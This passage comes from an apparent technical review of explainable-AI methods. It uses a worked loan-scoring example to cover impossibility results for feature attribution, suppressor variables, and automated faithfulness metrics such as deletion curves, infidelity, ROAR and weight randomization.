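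The range of inputs is a similar choice. For the applicant with all three features, {I} and {D} are minimal if the other features can take any values. But no single change alters the decision, so if the guarantee covers only applicants who differ from this one in at most one feature, the empty set is sufficient. The certified explanation is then that no particular feature was needed, which is correct but would be a strange explanation to give a customer. Image experiments face the same issue because they let each pixel change only slightly. Boumazouza and colleagues allowed a change of 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs, and averaged their results only over images where changes of that size could alter the prediction. A wider range makes the guarantee more meaningful, but makes the bounds looser and the subsets larger.

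Boumazouza and colleagues write that once sufficiency is guaranteed, size is the only measure left for comparing these explanations, and that smaller is strictly better. That preference is a convention of the field rather than a finding about the people who receive explanations. It is plausible at the extremes. On the large digit network, De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations that kept 452 of an image's 784 pixels, and they call these too coarse to be meaningful. But {I} and {D} are the same size, and an applicant about to leave a job would much rather hear about {D}, which guarantees approval without a steady income.

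## Proofs of what explanations cannot tell us

Researchers have also proved limits on what explanations can reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that an explanation simpler than its model could be faithful everywhere, and *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a version of this. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation that matches the model on every input computes the same function, so it has the same complexity. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model somewhere, though perhaps only on inputs that never occur in practice. Other limits concern questions people actually ask, such as whether an applicant would still get a loan after losing a steady income.

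### Attributions and the effect of a change

For the applicant with all three features in the loan model, changing a feature with a large attribution does not have a large effect, though it is natural to assume it would.

| Feature | Attribution | Score without this feature alone | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Low debt | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long residence | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

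The feature with the smallest attribution is the only one whose removal changes the score. The attributions are still correct Shapley values, because a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added.

Someone who sees only the attributions cannot correct for this, because a different model can produce the same ones. Suppose a second bank uses the score

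s = 0.1 + 0.3·I + 0.3·D + 0.2·R.

The same applicant also scores 0.9 at the second bank, and the attributions are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. But losing the steady income lowers the score there to 0.6.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem of this kind by treating questions about a model as hypothesis tests. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant while one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value, and the alternative that the output varies significantly. A test uses only the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Its specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a biased coin gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up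 to 1.

No test based on the attributions can do better than random guessing at the two banks. The hypothesis that removing steady income has no effect is true at the first bank and false at the second. Because the attributions are identical, any test rejects the hypothesis with the same probability p at both banks. Its specificity is therefore 1 − p and its sensitivity is p.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the additive completeness described earlier, with the average output over reference data as the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. If the class of possible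 models includes piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do, then for every test

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where both values are for the worst models in the class.

In a model that is a sum of separate functions, the two properties make a feature's attribution equal its function's value for this applicant minus the function's average over the reference data. Suppose the function for income is 0.7 at £30,000 and averages 0.5. The attribution is 0.2 whether a raise of £1,000 would increase the score, reduce it or leave it unchanged, because the function's values at other incomes can be adjusted to keep the average at 0.5. The proof requires reference data outside the neighbourhood in question and features with many possible values, so the loan model, with its yes/no features, only illustrates the theorem.

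The theorem shows that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong, but the second model might be one that nobody would ever train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks repeatedly on real data and compared SHAP and integrated gradients with the networks' actual behaviour. They tested whether attributions could show if the output rises or falls with a feature, using data about wine quality, and if the output depends on a feature at all, using CIFAR-10 photographs. In both experiments, the tests did about as well as random guessing. The failure therefore affects some ordinary trained networks too, although the experiments cannot show how many.

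Knowing that the model is linear restores a guarantee. A feature's attribution is then its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, so anyone who knows both values can work out the coefficient from the attribution, provided the values differ. The other way to restore a guarantee is to query the model instead of using the attribution. At either bank, one query is enough to find out how the applicant would score without a steady income.

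For continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that queries work if the output cannot change faster than some known rate. The test tries n random values of the feature and rejects the null hypothesis if any output differs from the others. It never rejects a true null hypothesis, and it misses a real effect with a probability of the form (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for q = 0.1 and n = 50. Without the limit on the rate of change, the feature's effect could be confined to a spike so narrow that the queries would probably miss it.

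Finding all the important features at once takes more queries. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) studies methods that mask random parts of an input and record the output, and proves that they almost certainly fail if the queries supply too little information. Finding the five important segments among 100 in an image means choosing from about 75 million combinations, which requires about 26 bits. If each noisy query supplied at most a quarter of a bit, no algorithm could do this reliably with fewer than about 105 queries. Dividing the image into smaller segments raises this number.

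### Recourse and robustness

People who want to change a decision need an explanation that points to a change they can make, which researchers call recourse. They would also expect nearly identical applicants to get similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that these two requirements can conflict.

An attribution is treated here as an arrow that shows a person how to change the input. The person can move the input by at most a distance δ and wants the output to improve by some amount. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can reach an input that gives this improvement, the arrow points towards such an input. The definition is lenient, since the arrow can have any length and can point towards any of these inputs. A method is robust if its arrows change continuously with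 the input.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. A method that points from the input to the nearest satisfactory counterfactual is always recourse sensitive, and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous. But for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, unless it is unreachable or already met, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

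The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only a move to the left works, and if x is above 0.75, only a move to the right works. Between these points, either direction works. The arrow must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, and if it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between them. At that point the person could still reach the goal, but the arrow has no direction. SmoothGrad's attribution for this function is 2x, so it fails at x = 0.

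Van Erven had a similar problem when his photograph for a Dutch railway card was rejected and he could not work out why. The paper's version is a photo checker that squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough. If the two are equally bright, the applicant can fix the picture by making the background either lighter or darker. For one such picture, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, and SHAP gave every pixel the same barely visible negative score. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, gave zero everywhere with automatically chosen image regions and the same large positive score everywhere with hand-chosen ones. Following any of these attributions would have left the contrast unchanged.

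For a model like x², the theorem rules out every possible attribution method. This does not hold for every model, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it to hold for most non-trivial ones, since adding a squared feature to a linear model can be enough. Counterfactuals have this problem only at inputs where two or more targets are tied for nearest, such as the centre of a circle when every point outside the circle is acceptable. Such ties are rare, but two almost identical people on either side of one can get opposite advice.

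Both properties are possible together if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. Each person then has a single nearest target, which moves continuously as the person's features change. This guarantee applies to yes/no decisions in which any feature can change. Linear classifiers satisfy the convexity condition, but few complex models do.

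Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of attributions. For x², the explanation would list both directions between −0.75 and 0.75, so no arrow would have to pass through zero. The list would still gain or lose an entry at −0.75 and 0.75, so robustness would need a looser definition. They present the idea as preliminary and don't give a theorem for it. If an explanation has to give a single direction, they would give up robustness, because the explanation's main purpose is to provide recourse.

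### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether an explanation of one prediction supports any firm conclusion about other inputs. The answer depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. They represent this knowledge as a class F of possible models, such as all decision trees. If f is the real model, x₀ the applicant and E the explanation method, then two smaller classes matter:

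F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀).

F_predict contains every model that is compatible with the prediction, and F_explain contains those that are also compatible with the explanation.

Suppose an applicant at the second bank sees the score of 0.9 and the three attributions. If the applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum of the features, F_explain contains only one model, and the applicant can work out all eight scores. If instead the model could be any table of eight scores, the prediction and attributions give only four equations for eight unknowns. F_explain then contains both banks' models and infinitely many others.

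An explanation can rule out some models without ruling out any predictions that matter. Günther and colleagues therefore consider a random sample of n further inputs, and call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, the models in F_explain can produce fewer combinations of predictions on that sample than those in F_predict. If the explanation is uninformative, every combination of predictions that was possible for those inputs before the explanation is still possible after it. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

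The results for four explanation methods, on continuous features, all follow the same pattern.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limited gradient | A function with limited gradient and curvature |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with at most K levels |
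| Anchor rule with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree with at most K levels |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with at most K levels |

A gradient shows how the output changes for tiny changes in the input. If the model can be any differentiable function, someone could alter it in a tiny region around x₀ to give it any gradient there, without affecting its predictions for the sampled inputs. Even if the gradient's size is limited, the gradient could still reverse within a tiny distance. Limiting the curvature prevents this because the gradient must stay similar for some distance around x₀, which restricts the predictions nearby.

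The SHAP values for x₀ depend only on the model's average output over the whole input space and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random input almost never shares a value with x₀. A deep enough tree can therefore give each input in a random sample its own tiny leaf and any output, while the SHAP values for x₀ stay the same. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it cannot give every input in a large enough sample its own leaf, and the SHAP values then restrict what the tree can predict.

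Two kinds of explanation are informative even for trees of any depth. The first is an anchor rule with no exceptions, because it fixes the decision throughout a region. The sufficient subset {I} gives such a rule in the loan model. If a rule is only 98% reliable, any particular sampled input could be an exception. The second is a counterfactual known to be the nearest, because every closer input then gets the original decision. Most counterfactual software searches for a nearby input without proving that nothing is closer, but a verifier could supply that proof for small networks.

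These negative results cover every model in the unrestricted class and almost every input, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues proved only that bad cases exist. They also hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchor rules, only if the rules do not overlap), even if the company that provides them is honest. Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the recipient already knows. For example, a SHAP explanation of a shallow tree is uninformative to a person who doesn't know that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend giving people both the explanation and information about how complex the model can be.

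The definition is very strict because it considers only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. A person may reasonably think a trained model is unlikely to behave strangely in a tiny region around their own application, and could then learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research, and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. The definition is also lenient about how much an explanation must rule out. A tree with 30 levels counts as simple enough for SHAP to be informative, although it can have more than a billion leaves and the explanation may rule out very little.

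### Suppressor variables

A model may rely on a feature that has no relationship with the outcome it predicts. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that most attribution methods mislead people about such features. They propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome, a requirement called the statistical association property.

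Their simplest counterexample has a target Y and two features, X1 and X2. X2 is independent of Y, and X1 = Y − X2. Suppose Y and X2 can each be 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Target Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | Model output X1 + X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

X2 alone is useless for predicting Y, since Y is 1 half the time whatever X2 is. With X1 alone, a model can be right 75% of the time, because values of −1 and 1 determine Y but 0 does not. X1 + X2 always equals Y, so the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1. X2 is a suppressor variable: it helps only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

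In the last row, SHAP gives all the credit to the suppressor, X2. The averages of X1, X2 and the output are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. X1 is at its average of 0, so its attribution is 0. X2 is 0.5 above its average, so its attribution is the whole difference of 0.5 between the output and the average output.

Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model would use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. An attribution method would then mark age as important, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to age.

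Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar case with continuous features and correlated noise. The best model's weight on the suppressor, relative to the informative feature, is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the informative feature and the suppressor. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Gradients give the suppressor importance, and so does permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens the predictions. Pixel flipping, a common automated test of faithfulness, removes features and checks whether performance falls. Removing a suppressor reduces performance, so an explanation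 that highlights one passes the test.

These attributions can be defended as true to the model. In the last row of the table, changing X2 from 1 to 0 while X1 stays the same changes the output from 1 to 0, so an explanation that gave X2 no importance would misrepresent the function. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right attribution depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. The paper compares interventional SHAP, which replaces missing features without regard to their correlation with the known ones, with observational SHAP, which preserves those correlations.

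For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues let simulated applicants change their most important features to average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional version chose the features. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version identified more of the 40. But it can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index in a model of mortality, because body mass index was correlated with the other features. Chen and colleagues concluded that most applications of XAI should be true to the model.

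Haufe and colleagues reply that people use explanations to draw conclusions about the world. A radiologist may reject a good model because the explanation highlights tissue unrelated to cancer. The weight a hiring model gives to a protected attribute may discriminate, or it may remove that attribute's influence from another feature, and the attribution alone cannot show which. In the example with X1 and X2, no change to X2 affects Y. Changing X2 in the real system would not affect the model's output either, because X1 would change by the opposite amount. The output changes only if somebody edits the recorded value of X2 and leaves X1 alone.

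Each side is right about a different question. An applicant who can change one entry on a form without changing the others needs to know how the function behaves. A doctor who wants to treat the cause of a disease needs to know about the patient, and an attribution that is faithful to the function can lead the doctor to target the wrong variable.

Observational SHAP does not solve the problem either. In the last row of the table, knowing only X1 or only X2 leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. The Shapley formula therefore gives each feature 0.25, so the suppressor still gets half the credit. Haufe and colleagues list both versions of SHAP among the methods that lack the statistical association property.

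The counterexample shows that these methods can highlight an unrelated feature, but not how often they do. If the features are uncorrelated with each other, a non-zero weight in the best linear model does imply an association with the target, because each feature's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. For correlated features, a method called Pattern uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, this is 0.25 for X1 and 0 for X2. Later versions extend Pattern to nonlinear models under their own conditions.

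Correlated features also make importance rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another. If steady income and low debt almost always occurred together, a model that used only income and a model that used only debt would make nearly the same predictions, but faithful rankings for the two models would put the features in opposite orders.

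The statistical association property also has a drawback. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that a measure that considers one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose that two independent features are each equally often yes and no, and that Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither feature alone is associated with Y, so a method with the property would have to call both unimportant, even though together they determine Y. A geneticist looking for two genes that cause a disease only in combination would need a method that violates the property, although Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary for using attributions in scientific discovery.

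## How automated metrics score an explanation

Researchers can prove properties of explanations only for small networks, so most papers on explanation methods report automated scores instead. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) tried to find every paper that had proposed such a score. They found 362 papers with more than 400 metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure faithfulness, and the others measure properties such as size, stability and running time. The researchers excluded four metrics as flawed or irrelevant, including one that gave higher scores to maps of important pixels that resembled the original image.

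| Family of metrics | Procedure | Papers that proposed a version |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Compare the explanation with features that people marked or researchers planted | 119 |
| Guided removal | Remove features in order of their attributions and record the output | 75 |
| Size | Count the features, rules or words in the explanation | 51 |
| Stability | Change the input slightly and compare the two explanations | 19 |
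| Random removal | Remove random features and compare the change in output with their attributions | 10 |
| Retraining | Remove features from the data and train a new model | 10 |
| Randomized weights | Scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes | 5 |

Dembinsky and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a metric or a variant of one, so the last column doesn't show how widely researchers use each family. They found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and they recommend comparing each score with that of a random explanation.

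### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the one that has the largest attribution, and records the model's output each time. If the attributions are right, the output should fall quickly. With n features, and with x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k removals, the score is the area under the resulting curve:

deletion = (1/n) · Σ ½ · [ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) ], for k from 0 to n − 1.

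The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

For the applicant with all three features in the loan model, "removing" a feature means setting it to 0. Steady income and low debt are interchangeable, so there are three removal orders to compare.

| Order | Score during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Score during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
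|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, residence | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Income, residence, debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Residence, income, debt | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |

The Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give the first order, which does best on deletion. The second order does best on insertion, because low debt adds nothing once steady income is present. Some researchers combine the two tests. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. The Shapley order scores highest on that measure here.

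An image has too many pixels to remove one at a time, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for image classifiers, removes them in 100 steps. It replaces the removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. The choice of replacement can change the score, so *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages the results for black, average-coloured and blurred replacements.

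A curve is hard to judge alone, but it can be compared with one made by removing inputs in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that masking time points in the order of their SHAP values degraded a sales forecast much faster than masking them at random. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and it stayed similar in five runs with different reference data. This is good evidence that the SHAP ranking carried information about the model, though even a weak ranking could beat a random order.

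Some explanation methods perform nearly the same operation as the test used to score them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses Value Zeroing, which sets features to zero and measures the effect on the prediction. If the test also measures changes in the predicted probability, this method should in theory get the best possible score. The researchers instead removed 5% of the tokens at each step and recorded how often the predicted class flipped. They expected this to weaken the method's advantage.

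### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations only name a set of features, without ranking them. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for such explanations in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the passages behind their answers. For an explanation E,

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only E kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with E removed).

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the highlighted features almost reproduce the output by themselves. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the output depends on them. With absent features set to 0, the applicant with all three features gets these scores:

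| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {I} | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 |
| {R} | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| {I, D} | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| {I, D, R} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

{I} scores better than {R} on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness is zero because low debt keeps the model's output unchanged when steady income is removed. A redundant feature always looks unnecessary when it is removed alone, even if the model relies on it.

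The full set of features gets the best score in both columns, although it explains nothing. Researchers therefore have to compare explanations of equal size or average the scores over several sizes.

The scores also depend on which output f represents. The subset {I} guarantees approval, so it is sufficient in the sense of the earlier proofs, but its sufficiency score here is 0.2 because the loan score drops from 0.9 to 0.7. If f is instead the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), {I} has a perfect sufficiency of 0, {R} has the worst possible sufficiency of 1, and both have a comprehensiveness of 0. This sufficiency metric also differs from the one that Dasgupta and colleagues defined, which is a probability over other applicants and is better when it is higher.

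### Infidelity

An attribution gives each feature a number as well as a rank, and deletion curves ignore the numbers. Yeh and colleagues proposed a score that uses them in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). A program draws a random change δ, subtracts it from the input, and compares the drop in output that the attributions φ predict with the drop that occurs. Infidelity is the average squared error:

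infidelity = E[ ( δ·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − δ) ] )² ].

In the loan model, δ can be the removal of any set of features, with all eight sets equally likely. The predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' attributions, which are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. This prediction is exactly right for four of the sets and 0.3 too high for the other four, which contain either steady income or low debt but not both. The infidelity is therefore 4 × 0.3² / 8 = 0.045. At the second bank, where the score is a plain weighted sum, the same attributions have an infidelity of 0. Infidelity can distinguish the two models even though their attributions are identical, because computing it involves querying the model.

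Attributions of 0.225, 0.225 and 0.125 would do better at the first bank, with an infidelity of 0.028, the lowest possible. But they add up to only 0.575, while the applicant's score is 0.8 above the baseline, so they violate additive completeness. A researcher who picks explanations by infidelity may therefore reject the Shapley values, and would choose different attributions again if the removals followed a different distribution.

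A related score, faithfulness correlation, measures only whether larger predicted drops go with larger real ones. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* computes it by removing 100 random sets of 7,526 colour values (about 5% of an image per set) and correlating the summed attributions with the drops in the prediction. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave this correlation unchanged but greatly worsen the infidelity score.

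### Inputs the model has never seen

All these scores come from running the model on altered inputs. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey, or a sentence with every third word missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may change because important evidence was removed or because the input is strange, and the score is the same in both cases.

In the loan example, suppose the bank had always turned away people with neither steady income nor low debt before they could apply. Two of the eight rows would then be missing from the training records, so the data would not determine the model's score for them. One trained model might give 0.3 to a person with only long residence, and another might give 0.8. The two models would score every applicant in the records identically, but the sufficiency of {R} would be 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

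Researchers have tried to make removal less disruptive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of an absent feature. The feature can take one fixed reference value, vary over reference data, or vary over only those cases that match the features still present. Under the second meaning, if all eight applicants are equally common, the sufficiency of {I} is 0.1 and that of {R} is 0.15, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05 without any change to the model. The second meaning can still produce impossible combinations of values. The third avoids them but requires estimating how the features depend on each other.

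For signals and images, a program can fill the gap left by removed data with values estimated from the surrounding data. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In each of 30 steps, they took the 1% of data points with the highest attributions and replaced them with values interpolated from the neighbouring points, plus a little random noise. The networks' performance fell at different rates for different methods.

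Interpolation also reduces a second problem, leakage. If a program paints a bird's beak grey, the grey patch is still beak-shaped, and a network may recognise the bird from its shape. A blurred or interpolated patch has a fainter outline.

### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every input in the training and test data.
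2. In each input, replace a fixed share of the features, starting with the highest attributions, by an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat this for larger shares, and for features chosen at random.

The new model was trained on images with grey patches, so the patches are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy falls much further than it does after random removal, the attribution method has found features that matter for the task. In a variant, researchers keep only the features with high attributions and check how well a new model learns from them.

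However, retraining changes what the score measures. It now tests a new model instead of the original, and the new model's accuracy shows how much information about the correct answer was only in the removed features. Suppose that steady income and low debt always occurred together in the bank's records, and that the original model used only income. A faithful attribution would give all the credit to income. But once income was removed, a new model could learn to make the same decisions from debt and lose no accuracy, so the faithful attribution would fail under ROAR.

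Leakage can cause the opposite error, because the new model can learn to predict the answer from the shape of the patches. Dembinsky and colleagues add that ROAR measures the average value of a method's choices, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a particular decision is right. It also requires retraining for every method and every share of removed features. ROAR therefore suits research on explanation methods better than checking an explanation that a bank is about to send to a customer.

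### Randomizing the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in 2018. The test randomizes the weights, usually layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares each new attribution map with the original. If the maps stay similar, they depend mostly on the input or on the network's architecture. In early experiments with image classifiers, some methods produced almost the same map for a trained network and one with random weights.

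Arends and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For all 12 methods, the correlation with the original maps dropped within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's accuracy. For nine methods it fell to nearly zero. The maps from plain gradients (often called saliency maps), SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even after every layer had been randomized.

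Later work corrected the test in two ways. Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the order of randomization. The test scrambles the layers near the output first, while the layers near the input keep their trained weights and still respond strongly to the same parts of the input. Even a faithful map should therefore change only partly at that stage. This can't explain the results for the three methods in the heart study, where the correlation remained after complete randomization. Hedström and colleagues (2024) averaged the comparison over several noisy copies of each input, because comparing a single pair of maps can give erratic results.

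Passing the test is a minimum requirement at best. A method that returned new random noise each time would pass perfectly, since its maps would never resemble each other. Kindermans and colleagues (2019) offer a complementary test, which checks whether an explanation changes when it shouldn't. They shifted every input by a constant and adjusted the first layer to cancel the shift. The network's computation stays the same, so any change in the explanation is an error.

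Arends and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, starting from different random weights, and compared their maps. The average correlation between networks was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82, and Guided GradCAM the least, at 0.29. SmoothGrad's high consistency is hard to interpret because it also kept some correlation after randomization. Part of its consistency may come from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same for every network. Low consistency is hard to interpret too, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of the signal.

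### Stability, size and the quality of counterfactuals

Stability scores compare the explanations of similar inputs. Yeh and colleagues used the largest change within a small distance r:

sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a larger input change can produce a larger change in the explanation without necessarily worsening the score. Some versions consider only inputs that receive the same prediction. Programs usually estimate the maximum ratio from a limited number of altered inputs, so the true maximum can be higher. Anani and colleagues' pixel-level certificates address this by proving a limit.

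These scores assume that a small change to the input doesn't change how the model reaches its output. In the loan model, consider two applicants with steady income and long residence, one with high debt and one with low debt. The model gives both 0.9, but the correct Shapley values are 0.6, 0 and 0.2 for the applicant with high debt and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the one with low debt. This change of 0.42 in the attributions reflects a real difference, even though it looks like instability, because only the applicant with high debt would lose the loan without a steady income.

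Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compares methods for explaining networks that outline objects in images. A method that altered regions of the image and observed the effect did best on deletion but was the least stable, while a gradient-based method was the most stable and the fastest.

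Size is the simplest property to score. A program can count the features with an attribution above some threshold, the rules in a rule set or the words in a text. It can also measure how concentrated the attributions are, which requires no threshold. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total (ignoring signs), the entropy −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ is 0 when one feature has the entire total, and highest when all features have equal shares. The attributions 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. The calculation doesn't use the model, so an explanation that picks a single feature at random gets a perfect score. Researchers use size as a stand-in for how easily people can take in an explanation, but confirming that it is a good one requires testing with people.

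Counterfactuals have their own metrics. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the decision. Proximity measures how far they are from the original input, and sparsity measures how many features they change. Actionability is the share that respect limits on what a person can change, and plausibility measures how closely they resemble real data. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that many of these goals conflict. For example, the counterfactual nearest to an applicant may be unlike anyone in the records, and a more realistic one may require more changes.

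Researchers who develop counterfactual methods often build one or more of these metrics into the search, then report that their method scores well on them. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this is circular, because a metric may stop being a reliable check on a method that optimizes it. Stefanowski's solution is to generate counterfactuals with several methods, discard any counterfactual that another beats on every criterion, and choose among the rest.

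### Known answers

None of the tests so far compares an explanation with a correct one. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 papers that compare explanations with a reference answer in the dataset. In 69 of them, people supplied the answer, for example by marking the words that justify a film review's rating or drawing a box around the dog in a photograph. These papers measure plausibility, because the model may have used different features from the ones people would use. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow and gets a low score. A map that always highlights the centre of the image can score highly because photographers tend to put the subject there.

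The other 50 papers use synthetic data, where researchers decide in advance which features determine the correct answer. They may hide a small trigger in some images, build a mosaic from pictures of different animals, or calculate the label from a formula. This works only if the model has learned the intended rule and no other. Another 12 papers avoid this problem by explaining a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree or a linear formula.

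Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran one of the larger early tests of explanation methods against known correct answers. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of separate terms, so they knew exactly how much each term contributed. Where a term combined several features, they compared its contribution with the sum of those features' attributions. SHAP came closest to the correct answers, but all five methods tested became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions.

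They also trained models on three tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. On a scale where 0 means the attributions point in exactly the right direction, SHAP's average error was at most 0.05, and LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. The test suits SHAP, which aims to compute contributions that add up to the output. The test is also lenient about interactions. In the loan model, "income or debt" is a single term worth 0.6, so attributions of 0.3 and 0.3 would be as correct as 0.6 and 0.

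Older experiments also cast doubt on fidelity, a simpler score for how closely a readable model matches the original model's decisions. A close match does not guarantee that the readable model has found the features behind those decisions. Stefanowski cites 2021 work by Guidotti in which rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew.

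### How current methods compare with planted answers

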